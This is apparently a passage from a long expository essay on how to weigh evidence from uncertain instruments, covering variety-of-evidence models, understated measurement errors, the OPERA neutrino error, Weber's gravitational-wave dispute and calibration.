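The connection can help when the hypothesis is unlikely. If the probability of early traders were only 10%, the same expert's opinion would put overall trust at 44% and the likelihood ratio at 3.7. An unconnected theory that produced the same 44% would give a ratio of only 3.0. Such connections are common in advanced science. Bovens and Hartmann mention the top quark, which physicists expected because of the Standard Model of particle physics, and they used parts of the same model to analyze the data.

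The archaeologists could raise trust in the technique most directly by calibrating it on objects with dates that a reliable mason chiselled into them. If a is 0.5, a faulty technique has a 25% chance of getting two such objects right, so two correct answers multiply the odds that the technique is reliable by 4. Trust then rises from 50% to 80%, and the likelihood ratio for a later yes rises from 3 to 9.

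Often there are no objects of known date, and the archaeologists can only compare the new technique with an older one that is itself uncertain. Agreement may then lower confidence. Suppose that the new technique has a 40% chance of being reliable, the older one has a 50% chance, and a is 0.5 for both. They agree that two further pots are old, although each pot had only a 10% chance of being old. Both pots really are old only 1% of the time, whereas two faulty techniques would give these four yeses about 6% of the time. Trust in the new technique falls from 40% to 11%, and the likelihood ratio for a yes about the original pot falls from 2.3 to 1.3. With s for the older technique's chance of being reliable and f for each further pot's chance of being old, agreement on both pots lowers confidence when

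f²s(1 − a²) + (1 − s)a²(f² − a²) < 0

This effect requires f to be smaller than a, so it never follows from agreement on results that were at least as likely as a faulty yes. In calibration, therefore, agreement about ordinary cases builds trust better than agreement about startling ones.

Using separate instruments to check the two pots isn't always better either. If a and f are 0.5 and the older technique has an 80% chance of being reliable, agreement with it on both pots multiplies the new technique's odds of reliability by 3.4, compared with 3.24 for agreement with two separate techniques, one for each pot. A single older technique becomes more credible by agreeing twice, which makes the new one more credible too. This small difference reverses the earlier comparison at ordinary values, where two instruments were better than one. Bovens and Hartmann write that this contrast first drew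 them to the subject.

### Random answers and stuck instruments

All of these results assume that a faulty technique answers at random each time. This assumption matters little for one report but much more for repeated reports. With r and a at 0.5, five yeses about the same pot give a likelihood ratio of 33, because a technique that answers at random has only a 1 in 32 chance of giving five yeses. If a faulty technique is instead stuck on one answer, equally likely to be yes or no, then its first yes will always be followed by four more, and the ratio after five yeses is 3, the same as after one.

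Claveau (2013) argues in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that stuck instruments are much closer to what scientists worry about. He imagines someone who uses the correlation between the prices of two types of fish in a Rotterdam market as evidence about French unemployment. The correlation is worthless for that purpose, but the software will give the same number every time. Yet on Bovens and Hartmann's model, someone who knows the number is worthless and has just seen a positive correlation should be no more confident of seeing one again when they rerun the calculation.

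Claveau's other example is OPERA's faster-than-light result. Suppose the team had rerun the experiment with the same set-up, before finding any fault, and had obtained the same result. Claveau thinks other physicists would have been unmoved, because they already suspected a constant error, which would have affected the rerun too. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, however, the physicists should trust the apparatus more after each such rerun.

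Claveau divides faulty instruments into those that always give a yes and those that always give a no. A researcher who searches the data until a wanted answer appears is effectively an instrument of this kind, and so is an animal test for a side effect that a drug has in the animal but not in people. On this division, a second report from the same source adds nothing, and one report from each of two independent sources is always better than two from the same source.

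Trust in the technique also no longer recovers after a surprising result. If a pot had a 1% chance of being old, trust drops to 2% at the first "old" result and stays there however often the archaeologists repeat the test. Calibrating only on objects known to be old doesn't help, because a technique stuck on "old" gets them all right, and the likelihood ratio for the pot remains 3. Testing the technique on one object known to be recent would reveal the fault.

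Usually nobody knows whether a faulty instrument would answer at random or be stuck, but even a small chance that it is stuck limits how far repeated results should move belief. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that one faulty instrument in ten is stuck, half of these on yes. The prior chance that the instrument is stuck on yes, k, is then 2.5%. Five yeses give a likelihood ratio of about 14, and more yeses cannot raise it above 1 + r/k, which is 21. Someone who wants a stronger conclusion has to lower k, for example by checking that the instrument can give a no.

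The variety-of-evidence thesis holds only partly in Claveau's model. When two sources share some but not all of their possible faults, making them more independent can weaken the support they give. This happens only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable, and Claveau suggests that the thesis may tacitly assume better sources than that. But Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found failures even with sources that are probably reliable. In one of their examples, a single source reports on two consequences of a hypothesis. The source has a 75% chance of being reliable and, if faulty, a 33% chance of always reporting yes. Each consequence has a probability of 33% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. A first yes raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second yes about the other consequence lowers it to 67%, whereas a second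 yes about the same consequence would have left it at 79%.

The chance that the source is stuck on yes grows from 8% to 39% and then to 67%, because the second consequence was still unlikely to be true when the source gave its second yes. If a faulty source answered at random instead, the same numbers would give a rise from 79% to 80%. The drop that Bovens and Hartmann discovered can therefore be larger, and can occur with better instruments, when faulty instruments are stuck on one answer rather than answering at random. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

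### Instruments that are neither perfect nor worthless

Real instruments are often partly reliable. Osimani and Landes explain in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the philosopher Erik Olsson allows reliability to take any value from always right, through random, to always wrong. Suppose an instrument is right with some fixed but unknown probability, and its errors are otherwise independent. A user who considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely can learn nothing from it about whether the pot is old, because an unbroken run of yeses is just as likely from an instrument that is usually wrong about a recent pot as from one that is usually right about an old pot.

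The user has to begin with some trust in the instrument to learn anything from it. If the user considers each possible accuracy likely in proportion to its size, the average accuracy is two thirds and the likelihood ratio after n yeses is n + 1, which gives 2 after one yes and 6 after five. Repetition helps here, but far more slowly than with Bovens and Hartmann's random answers. If the trust was misplaced and the instrument is nearly always wrong, its consistent false answers make the user increasingly confident of something untrue.

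Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, object that in Bovens and Hartmann's model no run of agreeing results ever looks too good to be true. In their own model, a reliable instrument makes random errors, while a biased one favours yes but can still give a no. Suppose a reliable instrument has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a biased one gives a yes for 99% of old pots and 95% of recent ones, and an instrument is equally likely to be either kind. One yes then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, while five yeses from the same instrument about the same pot have a combined ratio of 1.7. A reliable instrument would probably have missed an old pot at least once in five attempts, so five yeses in a row are evidence of bias. If the pot was as likely to be old as not, they lower the probability that the instrument is reliable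 from 50% to 16%.

The next table shows how much the choice of model affects the likelihood ratio. In the rows with both reliable and faulty instruments, the two kinds are equally likely.

| Assumption about the instrument | One yes | Two yeses | Five yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, or answering at random | 3 | 5 | 33 |
| Perfect, or stuck on yes or no | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown accuracy, averaging two thirds | 2 | 3 | 6 |
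| Reliable with random errors, or strongly biased | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| A separate instrument each time, perfect or answering at random | 3 | 9 | 243 |

After one yes, the answers are fairly close together. After five yeses from a single instrument, they range from 1.7 to 33, although the reports are the same in every row. The archaeologists cannot tell from the yeses alone which row applies, so they need other information about how the technique fails.

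Osimani and Landes also find cases in which repeating a test with one instrument is better than using two independent ones. In their model, which strategy is better depends only on whether a positive result from the biased instrument would have a higher likelihood ratio than one from the reliable instrument, not on how probable the bias is. A strongly biased instrument has a ratio close to 1, so in most realistic cases independence is better, as scientists usually assume. This is a more useful defence of varied evidence than a universal rule would be, because researchers can use it to decide which property of the suspected bias to investigate.

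Some faulty instruments fit none of the rows. Claveau sets aside instruments with a constant offset, such as a badly synchronised clock, whose reports are wrong but still informative. Bovens and Hartmann warn that their independence assumptions also fail for an instrument that accurately measures the wrong thing.

Suppose that the dating technique has a 50% chance of working properly, and otherwise only detects whether the pot lay in damp soil. If 80% of old pots and 40% of recent ones lay in damp soil, the probability of a yes is 90% for an old pot and 20% for a recent one. The ratio is 4.5, which is higher than for a random or stuck technique because damp soil is some evidence of age. Dating the pot again gives the same result and leaves the ratio at 4.5. Testing other old pots from damp soil would not show whether the technique was only detecting damp soil, since it would get them all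 right either way. The archaeologists would have to test it on a pot known to be recent from damp soil, or on one known to be old from dry soil.

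## How often stated measurement errors turn out too small

Archaeologists with a new dating technique can only guess how likely it is to have a hidden fault. For older kinds of measurement, researchers can check past results, because scientists have long published uncertainties with their values and others have since measured the same quantities again. Comparing the earlier and later measurements shows how often careful people missed something important while using methods they understood. People using a method that nobody understands have little reason to expect to miss less.

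### Old values of physical constants

Physicists keep measuring constants such as the speed of light more precisely, so a modern value can stand in for the truth when checking whether the range given by an older measurement contains it. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, did this for historical measurements and for the values recommended to other scientists. One of their scores, the surprise index, is the share of true values that fall outside ranges meant to contain 98% of them, so it should be about 2%.

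They found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. Psychologists had found similar overconfidence when they asked people to give ranges for uncertain quantities. The comparison is fair because physicists also have to rely partly on judgement when they estimate systematic errors.

Stated errors may turn out too small partly because of how laboratories estimated them. Youden noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that laboratories often relied on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows the random error but misses any fault that stays the same throughout.

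### Forty-one thousand measurements

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and studies in which many laboratories measured the same thing. Each quantity had at least five measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. Bailey did not try to decide which values were true. He compared every measurement of a quantity with every other, and divided the difference by the combined uncertainty of the two:

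z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another reports 110 ± 4, the combined uncertainty is 5 and z is 2. If errors are normally distributed and the stated uncertainties are right, z should be above 2 for 4.6% of pairs and above 5 for fewer than one pair in a million. The table shows Bailey's results, including a small extra set of measurements of seven physical constants. The last column gives the value of z that 95% of pairs fall below.

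| | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 | 95% of pairs are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |

In the comparisons between laboratories, disagreements of more than five combined uncertainties were about 200,000 times as common as the normal distribution predicts, and even in medicine they were about 35,000 times as common. Small disagreements were much closer to the prediction. In particle physics, for example, 41% of pairs differed by more than one combined uncertainty, when 32% were expected to. Scientists seem to judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, but very large errors are far more common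 than they allow for.

Making every uncertainty larger would not solve this. If particle physicists had doubled all their uncertainties, 0.4% of pairs of measurements would still have differed by more than five combined uncertainties, about 7,000 times the rate a normal distribution predicts.

Bailey argues that old and careless work is not the main cause of the large disagreements, since 93% of the data from comparisons between laboratories were less than 16 years old. Journals also could not have produced the pattern by publishing only striking results. If errors were normally distributed, journals would have had to reject millions of studies for each false result five standard deviations out.

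He suggests instead that researchers look for systematic errors by changing the conditions and seeing whether the result holds. They are more likely to find larger errors, but they can make only a few truly independent checks, so they miss some large ones. This is plausible, but his mathematical version also assumes a particular pattern in the sizes of the errors before anyone checks. He supports that assumption mainly by analogy with failures in other complex systems, such as power grids.

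The identified causes vary. In 1996 a team at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, published a value for Newton's gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but false assumption about one part of the apparatus. At the US standards institute, NIST, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

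Bailey's figures are only a rough guide to how often measurements go wrong. Some of the disagreement in medicine reflects real differences, because a treatment may work differently in different groups of patients. Two measurements can also agree and both be wrong. Physics results published around the same time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that researchers share methods or are influenced by what they expect to find. Researchers also check surprising results more carefully, so some of the worst errors are never published.

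Six leading national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements when they compared physical standards such as mass and length. But large disagreements were common again when they compared chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon. An institution's good record with one method is therefore weak evidence about how it will do with another.

### Measuring the missing error

When several laboratories measure the same thing, their results show whether the stated errors are large enough. The usual measure is the Birge ratio, which divides the observed scatter by the scatter that the stated errors predict. It is named after the American physicist Raymond Birge. As Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, recounts, Birge in 1929 began the practice of periodically combining the best measurements of the physical constants. For N results the ratio is

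√( Σ[(xᵢ − x̄)/uᵢ]² / (N − 1) )

where x̄ is their average, with more weight on the more precise results. It should be close to 1.

Suppose three laboratories measure the lead in the same water and report 47, 50 and 53 micrograms per litre, each ± 1. The average is 50, so the results lie 3, 0 and 3 stated errors away from it. The squares of these distances add up to 18, and dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives a ratio of 3. If the stated errors were correct and normally distributed, a ratio this high would occur about once in 8,000 such comparisons.

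One remedy is to multiply every stated error by the ratio, which here gives ± 3. Another is to assume an extra source of scatter, which chemists call dark uncertainty, that affects all the laboratories but appears in none of their error budgets. Here it is √(3² − 1²), or about 2.8.

In this example the two remedies give the same answer, but they differ for a laboratory that claims to be much more precise than the others. If its stated error is ± 0.1, tripling it gives ± 0.3, while adding the dark uncertainty gives about ± 2.8. Adding the dark uncertainty is safer when nobody knows the cause, because a laboratory can reduce its stated error by taking more readings without removing the error from a contaminated sample.

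Dark uncertainty can be much larger than the known errors. Bailey reports that Thompson and Ellison examined 28 comparisons between national laboratories and found that in six of them the results were more than five times as scattered as the stated errors predicted.

Neither remedy can detect an error that all the laboratories share. If a faulty reference solution had made all three read 5 micrograms too high, they would have reported 52, 55 and 58, and the Birge ratio would still have been 3. A single laboratory with a new method has no other results to compare with its own.

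### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

The OPERA experiment shows how a large error can get past a careful team. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, analysed 16,111 neutrino events recorded over three years. The neutrinos travelled about 730 km, which takes light 2.4 milliseconds. They appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would, which would make them faster than light by 25 parts in a million, or about 7.4 km per second. On a normal distribution, a random fluctuation as large as OPERA's six standard deviations happens about once in half a billion tries.

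The team had taken many precautions. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm, and the Swiss and German metrology institutes checked the link between the clocks at the two ends. The physicists analysed the data with outdated timing values until they had finished the calibrations, so they could not steer the analysis towards a particular answer. They also compared day with night, one season with another, and low-energy neutrinos with high-energy ones, and found no significant differences. They wrote that no known systematic error could explain the effect, and they offered no theory of it.

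According to Bokulich and Parker, almost no physicist believed the result, and most were sure that the team had overlooked some systematic error. A faster-than-light neutrino would contradict special relativity, which has passed a great many tests. Earlier measurements of neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had also limited any difference from the speed of light to less than 2 parts in a billion, about 12,000 times smaller than OPERA's figure. At the speed OPERA reported, those neutrinos would have reached Earth about four years before the supernova's light. However, they had far less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so both results could in principle have been right.

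How much OPERA's six-standard-deviation result should have changed a physicist's mind depends on how common large hidden errors are. Suppose a physicist initially gave faster-than-light neutrinos one chance in a million. If a false result this extreme occurred only once in half a billion experiments, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 500 million, and the physicist should have become almost certain of the claim. Bailey's record suggests that such false results are far more common. In particle physics, 2.4% of pairs of measurements differ by more than five combined uncertainties and 0.4% by more than ten, and either measurement in a pair may be the one at fault. If a false result as extreme as OPERA's occurs 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at most 100, and the probability of the claim rises only to about one in 10,000.

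The main fault was the loose optical fibre, which carried the time signal from the surface to the clock underground. It delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. The error budget had allowed 1 nanosecond for the fibres. The drifting clock ran slightly too fast, which caused a smaller error in the opposite direction.

Physicists dated the fault using cosmic-ray particles that passed through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and dropped again in December 2011, when the team reconnected the fibre. All the neutrino data came from between those dates, so comparing one part of the data with another could not have revealed the fault.

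After correcting for both errors, the team found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a random uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, so the result is compatible with travel at the speed of light. Bokulich and Parker write that the corrected data showed the neutrinos to be slower than light, but the measurement was much too imprecise to show that.

### Safe errors or precise ones

If stated errors are usually too small, scientists could make them larger. Metrologists have argued about this since at least the 1960s, mainly over what to do when measurements of a physical constant disagree. As Bokulich and Parker describe the debate, supporters of safety want a range wide enough to cover the conflicting results and probably the true value, while supporters of precision would leave out the results they trust least and report a narrower range.

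At a conference in 1970, Peter Bender defended stating wide error ranges to be safe. He worried that people who discard awkward data will systematically understate their uncertainty, especially since choosing what to discard is a matter of judgement. Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond had argued in 1965 that such safety is an illusion, because a wide range can hide a disagreement that would have led to a discovery. For example, anyone who reports the lead measurements as 50 ± 3 has little reason to ask why one laboratory found 47 and another 53.

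Barry Taylor of the US standards bureau added that a narrow range provokes other scientists to repeat the measurement and prove it wrong. He admitted that this policy sometimes means keeping the wrong data, as happened in 1965 with the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. But he thought the precise but wrong value had been more useful than an average with a larger error. Few people needed the last decimal places, and nobody complained when the value changed.

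Bokulich and Parker say the choice between precision and safety depends on how the result will be used. Precision is often better in basic research, where a mistake does little harm and a discrepancy may be informative. When officials use climate data to make decisions, safety is often better because understating the uncertainty may be much worse than overstating it.

If the OPERA team had widened its stated uncertainty to 60 nanoseconds to be safe, the result would have looked unremarkable, and perhaps nobody would have found the loose fibre. The narrow range was useful to physicists looking for a mistake, but it would have been a poor guide for anyone betting on whether neutrinos travel faster than light.

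Scientists can often serve both purposes by listing the errors they have estimated and, on a separate line, their allowance for unknown errors. For a new method, though, there may be no similar measurements to base that allowance on.

### When there is no stated error

Given this record, users of a new method have good reason to distrust very strong conclusions from a single result. Suppose a hidden fault would produce a clear "yes" for 2% of false claims. A "yes" can then multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 50, however impressive the result looks. That would raise a 50% chance to 98%, but a 0.1% chance to only about 5%. Users would need evidence that hidden faults are rarer than this before treating one result as near-proof of something very surprising.

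Most pairs of measurements in Bailey's collection agreed reasonably well. In particle physics, 84% of pairs differed by no more than two combined uncertainties. The record therefore doesn't show that results from new methods are worthless. It also doesn't give an error rate for any particular new method. Bailey included only quantities that people had considered worth measuring at least five times, which leaves out many methods that failed early, such as those Blondlot used to detect N-rays.

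The scientists in these studies knew enough to estimate the usual size of their errors, and were wrong mostly about the extreme cases. In comparisons between laboratories, someone who wants a range that covers 95% of the differences can multiply the combined uncertainty by nine instead of two. Users of a method with no error model have no stated uncertainty to multiply, so they first have to test the method on cases where they already know the answer.

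## Calibration with known signals and the experimenters' regress

When people calibrate a method on cases with known answers, their reasoning has three steps:

1. The method gives the right answer on known inputs.
2. The unknown input resembles the known ones in every way that affects the method's answer.
3. The method will therefore probably give the right answer on the unknown input too.

Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, illustrates calibration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths. Glowing hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few wavelengths, known as the Balmer series, including 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres. Users have more reason to trust the spectrometer's results for other substances if it detects these wavelengths, and good reason to doubt them if it doesn't.

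If an unknown substance then gives a reading of 550 nanometres, its resemblance to hydrogen is easy to accept, because 550 lies between known lines and light of a given wavelength takes the same path through the instrument whatever its source. The hydrogen test gives much weaker support to a reading of 2,000 nanometres, which is far outside the range it covered. The earlier calculation, in which two correctly dated objects raised trust in a technique from 50% to 80%, assumed a similar resemblance between those objects and the ones dated later.

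Scientists can sometimes measure a known signal and an unknown one together. Chemists who recorded the infrared spectra of organic molecules in the 1940s sometimes had to put the sample in an oil paste. They knew the oil's spectrum, so if it appeared on top of the sample's, they knew the spectrometer was working during that measurement.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that calibration can settle a dispute about a new phenomenon, because of a problem he calls the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. But in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, in a passage quoted by Feiten, Collins objects that "we won't know if we have built a good detector" until it has given the correct outcome, which is what physicists need the detector to find out.

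The problem doesn't arise when there is another way to tell whether a device works. Collins also studied physicists who were trying to build a type of high-powered gas laser. Even an experienced builder found this very hard, but everyone agreed that a laser was working if it could vaporise concrete.

Without such a test, experimenters may take getting the expected answer as a sign that the apparatus works. Einstein and de Haas did this when they measured the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for systematic errors when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and eventually agreed on a different value.

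### Weber's bars

Collins's main example is the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, the tiny stretching and squeezing of space predicted by general relativity. Weber hung aluminium bars weighing about 1.5 tons in vacuum chambers. A wave with a frequency near 1,660 cycles per second would make a bar vibrate very slightly, and crystals attached to the bar would turn the vibration into a voltage.

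Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so a jump in one bar's voltage was only weak evidence of a gravitational wave. Weber therefore compared a bar in Maryland with another in Illinois and looked for jumps that occurred in both at once. To estimate how many would coincide by chance, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. A real wave would reach both bars almost simultaneously, so any coincidences found after the shift had to be accidental. In 1969, Weber reported that about seven coincidences a day were not accidental (Zuppone, 2018, *The Experimenters' Regress*).

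This was about 1,000 times the rate that physicists expected from general relativity, according to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. But Weber also reported that the signals were strongest when his detector pointed towards the centre of the galaxy, which a fault in the laboratory would not easily explain. James Levine, a critic who worked on a rival detector at IBM, thought that this pattern had probably persuaded many physicists to join the search. However, the pattern, which later disappeared, repeated every 24 hours. It should have repeated every 12, because gravitational waves pass through the Earth.

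Six other experiments found no waves, but Weber criticised all six, and some of his own critics found fault with five. He complained, for example, that IBM's bar had only a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector. Kafka and Schnupp tried to avoid such objections by making their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible. In 1974 Weber cited their Munich–Frascati group as the only other one to find a significant number of coincidences, but the final result they published in 1978 was negative.

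The critics also found mistakes in Weber's data analysis. Richard Garwin, Levine's colleague at IBM, described several in a letter to Physics Today, printed with Weber's reply under the title *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. Weber's program divided the data into records of 1,000 tenth-of-a-second intervals. If one bar's voltage jumped in the first or last interval of a record, the program wrongly matched it with the next jump in the other bar. David Douglass of the University of Rochester found that this error had produced nearly all the supposedly real coincidences on a four-day tape.

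Weber had also reported a 2.6-standard-deviation excess of coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. His group had assumed that both laboratories used the same clock time, but one used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. The matching signals were therefore more than four hours apart.

Garwin argued that gravitational waves could not have produced Weber's data even in principle. The coincidences all fell within a single tenth of a second, but Weber's electronic filter would have spread the effect of a real wave over a longer time. Levine simulated the apparatus and confirmed this.

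Levine also showed how easily selection could produce a signal. He took two unrelated streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments, and for each segment chose whichever of nine threshold combinations gave the most coincidences. The total was 258 above the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations.

Weber replied that his group had corrected the program and still found eight events a day on the disputed tape. He said other laboratories had made larger errors in processing it, and that he had never based a result entirely on the computer analysis of one series of tapes. In 1976 he published evidence that his signal did not depend on a particular choice of threshold. According to Franklin, nobody answered, because Weber had by then lost all credibility on the subject. Franklin adds that checking the claim would perhaps have required another physicist to reanalyse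 Weber's data.

### Pulses in place of waves

A null result means little if the detector could not have registered gravitational waves. Weber's critics therefore applied electrostatic pulses of known energy to their bars and checked that the pulses could be detected. They eventually persuaded Weber to do the same.

Weber used a nonlinear algorithm that measured changes in the strength of a bar's vibration, while his critics used a linear algorithm that also measured the vibration's phase, or timing. A pulse out of step with the existing vibration may change its timing but hardly change its strength, so Weber's algorithm could miss it. The critics could detect their calibration pulses with the linear algorithm, but neither they nor Weber could detect them with the nonlinear one.

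Weber accepted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses. But his own algorithm gave a larger signal in his data, so he concluded that gravitational waves must come in longer pulses than his critics expected. This is very close to the circle that Collins describes, since Weber was using the disputed signal to decide which analysis was better at finding the waves. His critics could still test the idea by applying his algorithm to their own data and by searching for longer pulses. They did both and found no signal.

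In 1970 Weber suggested that a bar might store energy and release it when a gravitational wave passed, which would make it more sensitive than calculated. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this by injecting pulses too weak to detect. None became detectable in two months. The group also injected five equal, stronger pulses in quick succession. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first pulse should have received the largest boost, but the group saw no significant change in height between pulses. These tests are good evidence against a general amplifying effect, but they can't exclude one that only gravitational waves trigger.

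The electrostatic pulses raised a similar doubt, because a pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One physicist who made this objection tried to calibrate his detector with the changing gravitational pull of a small rotating bar. But Collins (1985) points out in *Changing Order* that someone could object to that too, because the pull of a nearby moving mass is not a wave from a distant source. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the electrostatic calibration.

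### What the two sides establish

Franklin argues that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. The critics had exchanged data and programs, tried Weber's algorithm and calibrated their detectors, while Weber's analysis contained serious mistakes. No formal rule determined how many mistakes were too many, but Franklin thinks a judgement can be reasonable without one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he calls the case atypical. In most experiments the calibration signal is clearly suitable, and when there is doubt, physicists work hard to find out whether it is.

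Collins answers that he argued that the evidence did not force anyone to reject Weber's claim, not that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Physicists told him that they also judged experiments by things like a scientist's reputation, university and nationality. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins writes that each null result could have meant either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. The dispute ended only after Garwin published a forthright negative conclusion and others followed.

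Collins is right that calibration relies on a resemblance that a determined opponent can deny. His interviews give weaker support to the claim that no scientific criteria could have settled the matter because, as Feiten notes, scientists may use non-scientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

Only part of the case against Weber depended on whether the calibration pulses resembled gravitational waves. The pulses were evidence of the detectors' sensitivity, and without them the critics' null results would have been less convincing. But the programming error and the clock mix-up showed, independently of any calibration, that Weber's group could find coincidences where there were no waves, so rejecting the calibration would not have rescued Weber's results.

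Denying that injected pulses resemble gravitational waves also adds assumptions that make the defender's hypothesis less probable. Suppose a doubter gives strong gravitational waves a 1 in 100 chance of existing. Suppose also that, if they exist, there is a 1 in 10 chance that they come in long pulses and, independently, a 1 in 10 chance that bars respond to them differently from any pulse that people can inject. A hypothesis that needs both assumptions fits the null results better than the original claim did, but its starting probability is only 1 in 10,000. Physicists have since detected gravitational waves with far more sensitive instruments, and the waves are much too weak to explain Weber's results.

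### Calibrating with part of the result

Franklin's defence works best when physicists can calibrate an instrument independently of the result they use it to obtain. Slobodan Perovic, who wrote the encyclopedia article with him, argues that they cannot fully do this at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They calibrate its detectors partly during the experiments, and the calibration and the measurements depend on each other.

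Before the Large Hadron Collider started work, physicists expected to use the top quark, a very heavy particle discovered in 1995, to check the machine. The physicist Ken Bloom told reporters that "one man's discovery is another man's calibration", according to Symmetry's *How the LHC will make the top quark old news* (2009). Physicists also wanted to measure the top quark's properties more precisely.

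Top quark events can help calibrate the measurement of the top quark's mass. A top quark usually decays into a W boson and another quark, and the W boson often produces two jets, or narrow sprays of particles. Physicists can calculate the W boson's mass from the jets' energies and directions, and earlier experiments put that mass at about 80.4 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Suppose the calculation gives 76.4 GeV. Physicists can then raise all the jet energies by about 5% to bring the W boson to the right mass. If the same data first gave a top quark mass of 164 GeV, the correction raises it to about 173 GeV.

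Perovic concludes that philosophers like Franklin should stop insisting that calibration be independent of the outcome, but he thinks Collins's regress is too crude to describe what happens at the collider. The example supports him on both points. The W boson's mass came from other experiments, and adjusting the jet energies to match it does not guarantee the right mass for the top quark. If the corrected top quark mass had come out at 190 GeV, far from the value measured at an earlier accelerator, physicists would have known that something else was wrong. Calibration and measurement can share data without becoming circular, as long as the results can disagree in more ways than the adjustments can hide.

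### How closely a surrogate must match

A surrogate signal is a known signal that stands in for the one sought. It needs to match the sought signal only in the respects that affect the instrument's reading. Brass weights are a good surrogate for flour on a kitchen scale because the scale responds only to the force on the pan. They would be useless for calibrating a device that measures how damp flour is.

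The surrogate signal also has to pass through every part of the apparatus that might be faulty. If Weber's critics had fed their pulses straight into the electronics, they would have learned nothing about how the bar responded.

Experimenters can find out which differences between a surrogate signal and a real one matter by varying the surrogate. Suppose a group detects 90% of injected pulses that last a tenth of a second, but only 20% of those that last two seconds. It then runs two detectors for 20 days and expects 400 accidental coincidences, give or take 20. At seven a day, 140 real waves would arrive in that time. If the waves are short, the group should find 126 extra coincidences, more than six times the random variation, so finding no excess would be strong evidence against them. If they are long, it should find only 28, which it could easily miss. If the group had detected 90% of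 the pulses at every length, it would not need to know how long the waves last.

This works only for properties that people can vary. Drever's group could change the strength and timing of its pulses, but it could not calibrate with real gravitational waves. The problem is worst for a new phenomenon, because people choose the surrogate using a theory that they have not yet checked by observing the phenomenon. Weber's critics relied on general relativity, which was very well supported, but a less established theory would have given them a much less trustworthy surrogate. The same doubt arises when researchers test their tools on small neural networks with planted mechanisms.

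Scientists can occasionally establish a technique's reliability without a standard calibration experiment. *Calibrating Chromatography* (2022) argues that Mikhail Tswett did so in the early twentieth century, when he used a new way of separating substances to study chlorophyll. He appealed to material facts that chemists already accepted rather than to a theory of the technique, but his argument established its reliability only for chlorophyll.

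### Thermometers without a standard

Any known value used in calibration must have come from some earlier method. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that this chain of methods stops in practice because scientists adopt tentative assumptions and revise them when results conflict with them. She draws on the philosopher Hasok Chang's study of how people developed thermometers without a reliable one to start from.

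To mark a scale on a thermometer, its maker needs something that always happens at the same temperature. But checking that it does seems to require a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists early proposals, including the first night frost, melting butter and the hottest water a hand could bear.

People first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold. That sense was good enough to show that liquid in a glass tube rises as it gets warmer. This gave them the thermoscope, a device that shows which of two things is hotter but has no numerical scale. They could then use the thermoscope to correct their senses. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The thermoscope shows that the water has a single temperature. People had first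 trusted the thermoscope because it usually agreed with their senses, but when the two disagreed, they could sometimes trust the thermoscope instead.

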